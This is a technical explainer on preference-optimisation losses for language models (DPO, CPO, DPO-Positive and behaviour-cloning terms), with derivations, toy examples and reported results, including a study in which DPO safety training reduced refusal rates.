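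Part of the score's success may come from response length. Hidden embeddings in current models nearly all point in broadly the same direction, with over 99% of inner products positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. If every embedding were the same vector of length 1, the running pair, with 20 preferred tokens and 10 dispreferred ones, would score $20\times10-20^2=-200$. Swapping the labels would give $10\times20-10^2=+100$. The highest-scoring pairs did tend to have longer dispreferred responses. Razin and colleagues didn't include length difference among their simpler measures, so it is unclear how much the embeddings add beyond length. When filtering data, they divide each sum by the length of its response to avoid selecting pairs by length.

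### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The study's most serious result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, refuse more of them. They took 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour, and used 85% of them for training. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred over a non-refusal, and if both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

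Because the models already refused so often, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. These pairs resemble "No" and "Never". After one pass over the data, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on the test prompts. One prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. Llama had refused in both of its original responses, but it wrote the email after training.

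They then compared three remedies. The first added an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred response. The second kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The third used pairs from other models, each with one refusal and one compliant answer that human raters had labelled. The log-probability columns show the average change for the preferred responses.

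| Training | Log-probability, Gemma | Log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

In the filtered runs, the preferred refusals became far less likely, by a factor of about $10^{12}$ for Llama, yet the models refused more often. The probability must have gone largely to other refusals, so this displacement was benign. A fall in the preferred response's log-probability is therefore a poor measure of harm on its own, and developers also need to look at what the model writes in its place.

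Filtering did better than the SFT term even though Razin and colleagues had tuned that term's weight for the highest refusal rate. But 5% of the training set is only about 18 pairs, so the filtered runs also involved much less training. The comparison didn't include a random selection of 18 pairs, which would have shown how much this mattered. There is some evidence that the type of pair matters too. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset did.

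A fall this large may not be typical. Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate at which training remained stable, and a lower rate might have done less damage. They don't suggest that displacement always has such effects. But the experiment resembles a common situation in which a developer gives a fairly safe model more safety training on its own responses.

### An optimum at which both responses fall

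The analyses of gradients and embeddings describe small steps. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, examine the policy that training aims for. The RLHF objective charges a KL penalty over every possible response. They replace it with a penalty that covers only the set $S_x$ of responses that the dataset contains for the prompt:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{y\in S_x}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

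At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. A little extra probability on an unsampled response adds its reward. On a sampled response, it adds $r(x,y)-\beta\big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\big)$. Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest reward among the unsampled responses. If they hold any probability at the optimum, the two values must match, so for each sampled response

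$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}-1\Big).$$

If some unsampled response is at least as good as $y$, the exponent is −1 or lower, and $y$ keeps at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability, even if $y$ is the preferred response. A typical prompt has only two sampled responses, so some unsampled response can easily be at least as good.

The new objective leads to the same DPO loss because $r_{\max}$ and the −1 cancel in the difference between the two log-ratios, leaving $(r_w-r_l)/\beta$, as in the original derivation. An invented example with $\beta=1$ and one unsampled response shows how much the two optimal policies can differ.

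| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum with the full KL penalty | Optimum with the sampled-only penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Dispreferred | 0 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Unsampled | 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

Both policies have the same DPO loss on this pair, although the preferred response becomes more likely under one and loses almost two thirds of its probability under the other.

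The result shows that the DPO loss does not favour the policy with the full KL penalty over the one in the last column. It does not prove that training ends at the latter. In the sampled-only optimum, the displaced probability goes to the best unsampled response, which would be benign. A trained network has no rewards to identify that response, so it may move the probability to much worse ones.

In practice, DPO does keep the policy somewhat close to the reference model. When Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback, a larger $\beta$ produced a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. But the sum of the two log-ratios still fell steeply. Their remedy, C2-DPO, adds constraints on how much probability the pair can gain or lose relative to the reference model. It beat ordinary DPO on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, on three models with up to 13 billion parameters.

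### Whether dropping the reference model changes the risk

Displacement can occur whether or not the loss uses a reference model. The reference model affects only a pair's weight, and therefore only $C$ in Yuan and colleagues' formulas, so the preferred response becomes less likely under the same condition for DPO and for CPO's contrastive term. Razin and colleagues' theorems cover a broad family of losses based on the difference in log-probabilities, with or without a reference model. Llama's refusal rate fell by more than half under ordinary DPO, which uses a reference model.

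The amount of displacement can still change, because CPO puts more weight than DPO on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly and less on pairs that it ranks correctly. Whether this increases the total displacement depends on which group contains more of the similar pairs. Neither Razin and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tested the contrastive term alone, so their experiments don't settle the question.

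Other parts of the loss probably matter more. SimPO averages log-probability over tokens, so a long response no longer has a large gradient merely by being long. This makes the condition for the ideal outcome easier to meet when the two responses differ greatly in length, but doesn't guarantee that outcome. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on summaries of Reddit posts, the log-probabilities of both responses fell under DPO, and their per-token averages fell under SimPO. The preferred responses became more likely under the full CPO loss, which includes a behaviour-cloning term.

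## The behaviour-cloning term: definition and effect

The full CPO loss adds the SFT loss on the preferred response to the contrastive term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

If training lowered both of the running pair's log-probabilities by 10, the contrastive term would stay at 1.171, but with $\lambda=1$ the behaviour-cloning term would rise from 20 to 30.

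### Origin in robotics

The term comes from work on robot control. Xu and colleagues cite *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) for the regulariser. In that paper, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as opening a drawer. The training data were pairs of 64-step recordings, called segments, with a label for the better one in each pair.

Hejna and colleagues assume that people prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one whose actions are closer to the best possible ones. Two segments can have the same total reward but different regret. For example, if a robot earns reward only for reaching a goal, two segments that end before it gets there have the same total reward, even if the robot moved towards the goal in one and away from it in the other.

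In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an action's advantage over the optimal policy's behaviour is proportional to its log-probability under that policy. If later steps count as much as earlier ones, a segment's score is therefore a constant $\alpha$ times the sum of its actions' log-probabilities. Putting two segments' scores into the Bradley–Terry model gives a logistic loss on the difference between them. With tokens as actions and $\alpha=\beta$, this loss is CPO's contrastive term.

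The loss has the same weakness as CPO's contrastive term. Hejna and colleagues illustrate it with one situation and three actions, where people compared only the first two and preferred each half the time. A policy that gives the three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly chooses the action nobody judged. For a robot, an unfamiliar action can also lead to situations the data don't cover, for which the policy has learned nothing useful.

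Their main remedy was to multiply the dispreferred segment's score by a factor below 1, usually 0.5. Raising both log-probabilities by the same amount then lowers the loss. With $\alpha=1$, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy in the example and 1.43 for the second.

An appendix to the paper describes behaviour cloning as an alternative. This method limits the KL divergence from the data distribution to the policy, which leads to an SFT loss with a weight of 1. In the example, that loss is 0.69 for the first policy and 2.30 for the second, so it also favours the first.

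In CPO, Xu and colleagues train the policy to imitate only the preferred responses, so the behaviour-cloning term also teaches it which responses are good. Hejna and colleagues had the policy imitate the whole dataset, good and bad segments alike, to keep the robot's actions familiar. They chose the down-weighting factor for their main method because it "performed best" in their experiments, so their work gives only limited support for behaviour cloning as the regulariser.

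### From a limit on KL divergence to the SFT loss

Xu and colleagues start with the problem of minimising the contrastive term while keeping the average of $D_{\text{KL}}(p_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ below a small number $\epsilon$, where $p_w$ is the distribution of preferred responses. They then use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to turn the constraint into a penalty, so the objective becomes the contrastive term plus $\lambda$ times the divergence. They set $\lambda$ to 1.

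To simplify the divergence, they assume, as in Theorem 1, that an ideal policy gives each preferred response a probability of 1. This assumption caused trouble in the theorem, but here it is unnecessary. For any $p_w$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = -H(p_w) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

As in ordinary SFT, the entropy $H(p_w)$ is a constant, so only the NLL affects training. Suppose a sentence has two equally good translations and each is the preferred response half of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.69. A policy that gives each translation a probability of 0.5 has a divergence of zero and an NLL of 0.69, both the lowest possible values.

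The derivation doesn't justify setting $\lambda=1$. In a constrained problem, the right multiplier depends on $\epsilon$, and it is zero if the policy with the lowest contrastive loss already satisfies the limit. A fixed multiplier keeps pushing the policy towards the preferred data, however close it already is. Under Xu and colleagues' assumption, a small $\epsilon$ would also be unrealistic. Even with $\epsilon=1$, the policy would have to assign a probability of about 37% to the exact wording of a typical preferred response, whereas the preferred response in the running pair has a probability of about two in a billion. In practice, $\lambda$ is a setting to tune, like $\beta$.

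### The CPO gradient

Let $m=\beta(S_w-S_l)$ be CPO's margin, where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are again the log-probabilities of the whole preferred and dispreferred responses. Differentiating both parts of the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\lambda+\beta\sigma(-m)\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

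Training pushes the preferred response up with weight $\lambda+\beta\sigma(-m)$ and the dispreferred one down with weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$. For the running pair, $m=-0.8$, so the weights are 1.069 and 0.069. The downward weight cannot exceed $\beta$, so at these settings the upward weight is always at least 11 times as large. As the margin grows, the contrastive weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$ shrinks towards zero, while the supervised weight stays at $\lambda$.

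These weights show how the term affects likelihood displacement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ again be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let $c=\beta\sigma(-m)$. After a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx\eta\big[(\lambda+c)\|g_w\|^2-c\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big],$$
$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx\eta\big[(\lambda+c)\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-c\|g_l\|^2\big].$$

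With the contrastive term alone, the preferred response becomes less likely when the inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. Adding the behaviour-cloning term raises this threshold to $15.5\|g_w\|^2$ for the running pair, which the inner product can exceed only if the dispreferred response has a far larger gradient than the preferred one.

But the dispreferred response now becomes less likely only if the inner product is below about 6% of $\|g_l\|^2$. When two responses share much of their wording, both will usually become more likely, as Hong and colleagues saw in ordinary SFT on preferred responses.

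Subtracting one change from the other gives the change in the log-probability gap:

$$\eta\Big[c\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2+\lambda\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big)\Big].$$

The part that contains $\lambda$ is negative when the inner product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which is also the condition for the contrastive term to lower the probability of the preferred response. So on every pair where the behaviour-cloning term prevents displacement, it also slows the margin's growth, and if $\lambda$ is large enough, the margin shrinks.

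### Summing or averaging over tokens

All of these weights are for an NLL summed over a response's tokens, as in Xu and colleagues' formula. Many programs average it instead, partly because PyTorch's standard cross-entropy function does so by default. Averaging divides each token's contribution to the NLL gradient by the length of the response. If the contrastive term still uses total log-probabilities, each token's contribution to that term's gradient doesn't shrink in the same way.

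The table compares the running pair with a pair ten times as long, which has 200 preferred and 100 dispreferred tokens and the same average log-probabilities. The longer pair's margin is −8. The last column gives the multiple of $\|g_w\|^2$ that the inner product must exceed before the preferred response becomes less likely.

| Preferred response | NLL | Supervised push per token | Contrastive push per token | Supervised share | Inner-product threshold |
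|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | Summed | 1 | 0.069 | 94% | 15.5 |
| 20 tokens | Averaged | 0.05 | 0.069 | 42% | 1.7 |
| 200 tokens | Summed | 1 | 0.100 | 91% | 11.0 |
| 200 tokens | Averaged | 0.005 | 0.100 | 5% | 1.05 |

With a summed NLL, CPO is mostly SFT at either length. If the NLL is averaged instead, the contrastive push is slightly stronger than the NLL term for the short response and 20 times as strong for the long one. The threshold for the long response is then 1.05, barely above the value of 1 for the contrastive term alone, so the behaviour-cloning term gives long responses little protection against displacement.

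A reported $\lambda$ therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the program sums or averages the NLL, and over which tokens. For a 200-token response, $\lambda=1$ with averaging is the same as $\lambda=0.005$ with summing. If the program averages over all tokens of the preferred responses in a batch, the conversion uses their mean length instead, and every token has the same weight in the NLL term.

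In the TRL library, $\lambda$ is the setting *cpo_alpha*, which Hugging Face tells users to set to zero for SimPO. TRL also records the NLL during training, and the documentation describes this number as the "mean negative log likelihood loss" for the chosen (preferred) response. The mean could be over tokens or over whole responses, but the size of the number usually shows which. For the running pair, it would be 1 with token averaging and 20 without.

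In Xu and colleagues' translation experiments, CPO produced clearly different results from SFT on the same preferred translations. This is weak evidence that less than 90% of the push on each preferred token was supervised. It is weak because supervised pushes from different examples can cancel out when a model already fits similar text, as theirs did, while a smaller contrastive push in a consistent direction could still have a large effect over a whole run.

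### The three-response model with the term added

In the one-parameter model with the responses No, Never and Yes, the two terms of the loss push $h$ in opposite directions. With the contrastive term alone, $h$ rises without limit and the probability of Yes approaches 1. At $h=0$ and $\beta=0.1$, the contrastive term pushes $h$ up with a gradient of magnitude $\beta\sigma(0)=0.05$. Raising $h$ lowers the log-probability of No at a rate of 1/3, so the behaviour-cloning term pushes $h$ down with a gradient of magnitude $\lambda/3$. The two gradients cancel at $\lambda=0.15$. With a larger $\lambda$, $h$ falls and No becomes more likely.

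The table gives the value of $h$ that minimises the full loss for several values of $\lambda$, and the resulting probabilities. Every response starts with probability 0.333.

| $\lambda$ | Best $h$ | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No finite value | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 | Approaches 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.255 | 0.170 | 0.575 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | −0.19 | 0.346 | 0.419 | 0.235 |
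| SFT loss only | −0.23 | 0.346 | 0.436 | 0.218 |

At $\lambda=1$, "No" is slightly more likely than at the start, but "Never" is now more likely than "No", so the model ranks its only training pair wrongly. Changing $\lambda$ can't make "No" both more likely than at the start and more likely than "Never", because the first requires $h$ to be negative and the second requires it to be positive. Even pure imitation can't raise the probability of "No" above 34.6%.

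A model that ranks the pair wrongly may still be preferable. At $\lambda=1$, the model answers No or Never 77% of the time, up from 67% at the start. If Yes is a harmful answer and Never is only a slightly worse way of refusing than No, this model is much better than one that ranks the pair correctly but nearly always answers Yes. It would be the worse of the two if Never were the harmful answer.

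The conflict arises because the model has only one parameter. If each response had its own adjustable logit, both parts of the loss would approach their minimum as No approached 100%, and the behaviour-cloning term would only rule out solutions in which Yes keeps some of the probability. Real networks fall between these two cases, at a point that varies from pair to pair, so a single $\lambda$ for a whole dataset will be too large for some pairs and too small for others. The right $\lambda$ also depends on $\beta$. In the toy model the balance point is $1.5\beta$, so at $\beta=1$ setting $\lambda=1$ would no longer stop No from becoming less likely.

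### A KL penalty to the reference model

The behaviour-cloning term trains the policy to assign high probability to the preferred responses, whereas RLHF's KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. The KL penalty is zero at the start of training, but the behaviour-cloning term for the running pair is already 22 and affects the policy's updates from the first step. If the preferred responses are unlike the model's usual output, the term moves the policy away from its starting point.

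The KL penalty also guards more strongly against text that neither the data nor the starting model would produce. Suppose garbled responses have a total probability of one in a million under the reference model, and the policy raises this to 40% while reducing the probabilities of all other responses by the same factor. The log-probability of every preferred response falls by 0.51, so the behaviour-cloning term rises by 0.51, while the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model is about 4.9.

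However, the comparison makes the reference model in DPO look more effective than it is, because the DPO loss never computes that divergence and would not change in this example. A developer can also use both restraints. Xu and colleagues added the behaviour-cloning term to the full DPO loss, and Hejna and colleagues tried a variant that first learns a reference policy by imitation and then scores segments by log-ratios to it.

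### An SFT stage before preference training

An SFT stage before preference training can use the same loss and even the same responses as the behaviour-cloning term, but it ends before contrastive training begins. In the three-response model, SFT would stop at $h=-0.23$. Contrastive training would then raise $h$ again, past zero and without limit, and Yes would still end up with nearly all the probability. Earlier SFT delays this outcome, while a behaviour-cloning term gives the loss a minimum at a finite $h$.

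The SFT stage mainly provides a good starting point. In their robot experiments without camera images, Hejna and colleagues spent the first 200,000 of 500,000 training steps on behaviour cloning, using both preferred and dispreferred segments. This initial stage helped in some cases and hurt in others. They suggest it helps when unfamiliar actions are especially harmful. Xu and colleagues started CPO from an SFT checkpoint, so they used both an SFT stage and a behaviour-cloning term.

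### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive, from 2024, also protects the preferred response, but only after its probability has fallen below its starting value. With $\hat r_\theta$ as DPO's implicit reward, the loss on a pair, which *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives in an equivalent form, is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big).$$

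According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used weights from 5 to 500 for the penalty in DPO-Positive. The penalty compares the policy with the reference model, so DPO-Positive doesn't save the memory or time that CPO saves.

In the running example, the preferred response is above its starting probability, so the penalty is zero and DPO-Positive's loss equals DPO's, 0.554. If the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses then fell to −30 and −40, DPO's loss would drop, but DPO-Positive's would rise to 2.04 with $\lambda=5$. While the penalty is active, the upward push on the preferred response is $1+\lambda$ times the downward push on the dispreferred one, or six times here.

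DPO-Positive's penalty is inside the logistic function, so a large enough fall in the dispreferred response's log-probability can cancel it. If that log-probability fell to −100 while the preferred response's stayed at −30, DPO-Positive's loss would be only 0.016, and its gradient on both responses would almost disappear. CPO's behaviour-cloning term would still be 30, and its gradient would be unchanged. This supports the objection in *Rethinking DPO* that dispreferred responses still strongly influence DPO-Positive.

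How far the preferred response's probability must fall before the penalty becomes substantial depends on $\lambda$. *Rethinking DPO* describes the penalty as substantial only when that probability approaches zero, but at $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=500$, a fall of 0.1 in the log-probability, or about 10% of the probability, subtracts 5 from the margin.

In the three-response model, with $h=0$ as the reference, any penalty weight above 3 keeps DPO-Positive at its starting point. Raising $h$ makes No less likely and activates the penalty, while lowering $h$ reduces the margin. CPO with $\lambda=1$ instead moves to $h=-0.19$, where No is slightly more likely but the ranking is wrong. DPO-Positive applies its penalty only when the preferred response's probability falls below the reference, whereas behaviour cloning keeps pushing that probability up even above the reference.

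*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (June 2026) uses the same abbreviation, DPOP, for a different method. It keeps the original pairwise loss unchanged and adds a penalty on the response that the reference model produces when it always picks the most likely next token. The penalty lowers the probability of a likely alternative to the preferred response.

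## The case for the behaviour-cloning term and the objections to it

Xu and colleagues derived the behaviour-cloning term from a limit on KL divergence, but did not explain why, or how strongly, the policy should be kept near the preferred responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a better argument based on over-optimisation. A policy trained to maximise a learned reward tends to find responses that are unlike those in the data and have learned rewards that are too high. To counter this, they choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. Solving that problem gives the DPO loss plus an SFT loss.

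### Training against the least favourable reward function

Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)$ be the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded verdicts under the Bradley–Terry model. It is low when the reward function $r$ fits the data. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}$ be a baseline policy, whose choice can wait. Liu and colleagues look for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)\Big\},$$

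where $y$ comes from $\pi$, $y'$ comes from $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and $\eta>0$ is a weight. The baseline is there because comparisons only carry information about differences between rewards.

The minimum over $r$ picks a reward function that gives the policy a low reward relative to the baseline, with a penalty for contradicting the data. The earlier dataset has one pair, in which "No" is preferred to "Never". A reward function can give "Yes" the lowest reward without fitting that pair any worse, so a policy gains nothing in the worst case by moving probability to "Yes".

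Solving this directly would require a search over reward functions for every candidate policy. Three steps turn it into an ordinary loss:

1. **Swap the maximum and the minimum.** Under conditions given below, the order doesn't matter. The KL penalty also makes the best policy for each reward function unique, so the policy found after the swap solves the original problem.
2. **Solve for the policy.** For a fixed $r$, the maximum over $\pi$ is the RLHF problem from the derivation of DPO. Its best policy is $\pi_r\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ and its value is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$, which leaves
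$$\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y')\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)\Big\}.$$
3. **Write the reward as a log-ratio.** Substituting $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$ cancels $\log Z_r$ in the first part and turns $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ into the DPO loss.

After dropping a constant, the objective for a trainable policy is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big].$$

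The second part is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses, with weight $\lambda=\eta\beta$. It appears because the most damaging reward function gives these responses high reward, and the best policy for that reward function makes them more likely.

The same steps work with a uniform distribution in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and they give the full CPO loss. Xu and colleagues' $\lambda=1$ with $\beta=0.1$ would correspond to $\eta=10$, which gives making the policy score badly ten times the weight of fitting the comparisons. The argument therefore supports the form of CPO's loss better than it supports the weight CPO puts on the behaviour-cloning term.

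### Assumptions and guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy $\pi$ that the data cover well. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The Bradley–Terry model is correct, and the set of candidate reward functions includes the true one. All rewards lie between 0 and $R$.
- A coverage coefficient $C$ is finite. It is large when a reward function can be right about the pairs in the dataset and still badly wrong about how $\pi$ compares with the baseline.
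- For the swap, the set of reward functions must be compact and roughly convex, so that some candidate does at least as well as the average of any two. Linear reward models with bounded weights meet this condition, but a neural network of fixed size generally doesn't.

With $N$ comparisons and suitable settings, the expected true reward of the learned policy falls short of that of $\pi$ by at most

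$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2(C^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]}{4\sqrt N}$$

with high probability, where $\iota$ grows with the complexity of the set of reward functions. The coverage condition is the attractive part. The data have to cover one good policy, and bad responses can be missing altogether.

The bound is useful for how quickly it shrinks as comparisons are added, not for its value. With $R=5$ and 60,000 comparisons, it is at least 55, although one policy can fall short of another by at most 5. The bound also assumes that training finds the exact optimum, which cannot be guaranteed for a language model.

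In the theorem, both $\eta$ and $\beta$ are proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so the weight $\lambda=\eta\beta$ is proportional to $1/N$ and should be a quarter as large when the dataset is four times as large. That makes sense for a term that guards against uncertainty, but developers usually tune $\lambda$ without regard to dataset size.

The bound also gives a reason to keep a reference model. Suppose $\pi$ always produces the same 20-token response, to which the reference model assigns a probability of 1%. The KL divergence in the bound is then 4.6. If the reference is instead uniform over the about $10^{94}$ responses of that length, the divergence is 216, and making that part of the bound as small as it was with the reference model would take about 2,200 times as many comparisons.

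### Which responses the baseline stands for

The SFT term trains on preferred responses only if the baseline is the distribution of those responses. Liu and colleagues choose that baseline in their experiments, but their theory requires only that the data cover the baseline. They mention the starting model's own responses as another option. The term would then equal the forward KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, up to a constant, and would contain no information about which responses are good.

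So the derivation justifies imitation as protection against errors in the reward. Any extra benefit from copying especially good responses needs separate evidence.

Liu and colleagues compared DPO with and without the term on two 7-billion-parameter models, using the training recipes of the released Zephyr chat models.

| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, with the term | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, with the term |
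|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 21.2 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 17.3 | 21.0 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |

With the behaviour-cloning term, the preferred responses stayed clearly more probable than under plain DPO, but the gains in quality were small. On held-out prompts from the training datasets, GPT-4 preferred the regularised Mistral model to the DPO model 56% of the time and the regularised Gemma model 54% of the time. Each comparison used 150 prompts, too few to distinguish those rates from an even split. In a separate run on Gemma, the term raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 45.3% to 49.9%.

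### Iterative reasoning preference optimisation

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter chat model, on the roughly 7,500 training problems of the mathematics dataset GSM8K. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, including its reasoning. The researchers paired solutions that reached the right final answer, as preferred responses, with solutions that didn't, as dispreferred responses, which gave 55,000–60,000 pairs. They also counted the human-written solution as a preferred response, in case the model never got the answer right.

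In each round, the model was trained with the DPO loss plus the NLL of the preferred solution, averaged over its tokens, with $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The trained model then generated new solutions for the next round and served as that round's reference model.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 65.2% |
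| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO after SFT on the preferred solutions | 60.3% |
| DPO with the NLL term, one round | 73.1% |
| The same, after SFT on the preferred solutions | 73.1% |
| DPO with the NLL term, four rounds | 81.6% |

Adding the NLL term to DPO improved the result by 11 percentage points on the same pairs. Each half of the loss did much worse on its own, and running SFT first and DPO afterwards also did worse than combining them. The log-probabilities are consistent with the likelihood displacement account. Under plain DPO the preferred solutions became less likely, especially after the SFT stage, while with the NLL term they became more likely. SFT alone raised the probability of the dispreferred solutions almost as much as that of the preferred ones.

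The effect is surprisingly large given how weak the averaged term looks. For a 200-token solution, the averaged term pushes each preferred token with a strength of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for the contrastive term at the start of training. But the contrastive term weakens as the margin grows. The two are about equal at a margin of 3, and at a margin of 5 the averaged term is more than seven times as strong. The averaged term therefore has little effect at first and matters most later, on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

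A second study on mathematics problems found that the behaviour-cloning term can also hurt performance. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B to solve problems with a Python interpreter, over several rounds of DPO on its own solutions. The table compares two starting points. MATH is a set of harder, competition-style problems.

| Starting point | Benchmark | DPO | DPO with the NLL term |
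|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes of SFT on 510,000 worked solutions | GSM8K | 83.9% | 81.7% |
| | MATH | 51.2% | 49.5% |
| 100 steps of SFT, then one round of DPO | GSM8K | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| | MATH | 27.9% | 30.1% |

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* argues that the behaviour-cloning term helps a model that hasn't yet learned the task. This is consistent with Pang and colleagues' results, since their model had no SFT on these problems. When they added an SFT stage, the term still helped, but that stage used only the solutions from one round.

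For the well-trained Gemma model, the term kept the log-probability of preferred solutions higher, as intended, but accuracy still fell. Partway through the third round, preferred solutions had an average log-probability of −126 with the term and −166 without it. Dispreferred solutions averaged −222 and −350, so the gap between the two kinds was only about half as large with the term. The study suggests that the term narrowed the range of solutions the model produced, which matters when those solutions supply the next round's training data.

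The learning rate also matters. At $10^{-6}$, plain DPO ruined this model's reasoning within a few steps. At $2\times10^{-7}$ or $4\times10^{-7}$, with freshly generated solutions, it improved the model without an NLL term. Pang and colleagues used $7\times10^{-7}$ on a different model, so their rate isn't directly comparable, but a developer whose preferred responses are losing probability should probably try a smaller learning rate before adding another term.

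### Use in released models

Meta used the term in Llama 3, with a weight of 0.2 on the NLL of the preferred response. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), this was to preserve the desired format and stop the preferred responses from becoming less likely. Meta also removed formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both responses, as the shared endings did in the sentiment experiment, so the loss pushes their likelihood up and down at once. Meta found that this could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly.

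*Rethinking DPO* also lists Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B (2024) among the early models trained using DPO with an NLL term. *Atla Selene Mini*, a model for grading other models' answers, followed in January 2025. Its developers started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained it to write a critique followed by a verdict. They tried weights of 0.5 and 1 for the NLL term and chose 1.

These choices show that experienced developers found the term useful, or at least harmless. They are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the term was one of many changes in each recipe.

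Developers can also restrain the policy by raising $\beta$. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (October 2026) describes DPO on Japanese models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, using the SFT models as references and $\beta=0.5$, five times Rafailov and colleagues' default.

The LLM-jp training pairs contain sequences of up to 64,000 tokens, and the loss sums log-probabilities over the whole response. For a 10,000-token response, an NLL term averaged over tokens, with Pang and colleagues' weight, would start 2,500 times weaker per token than the contrastive term.

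### Whether imitation takes over

*Rethinking DPO* objects that a weight large enough to stop the preferred response from losing probability lets the NLL term dominate training. The CPO gradient showed the same imbalance. The paper concludes from it that the policy will overfit the preferred responses and drift far from the reference model, and that the right weight will be hard to find. In plots of the loss for a single pair, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 left DPO's behaviour almost unchanged, a weight of 1 worked well, and a weight of 10 pulled the policy far from the reference.

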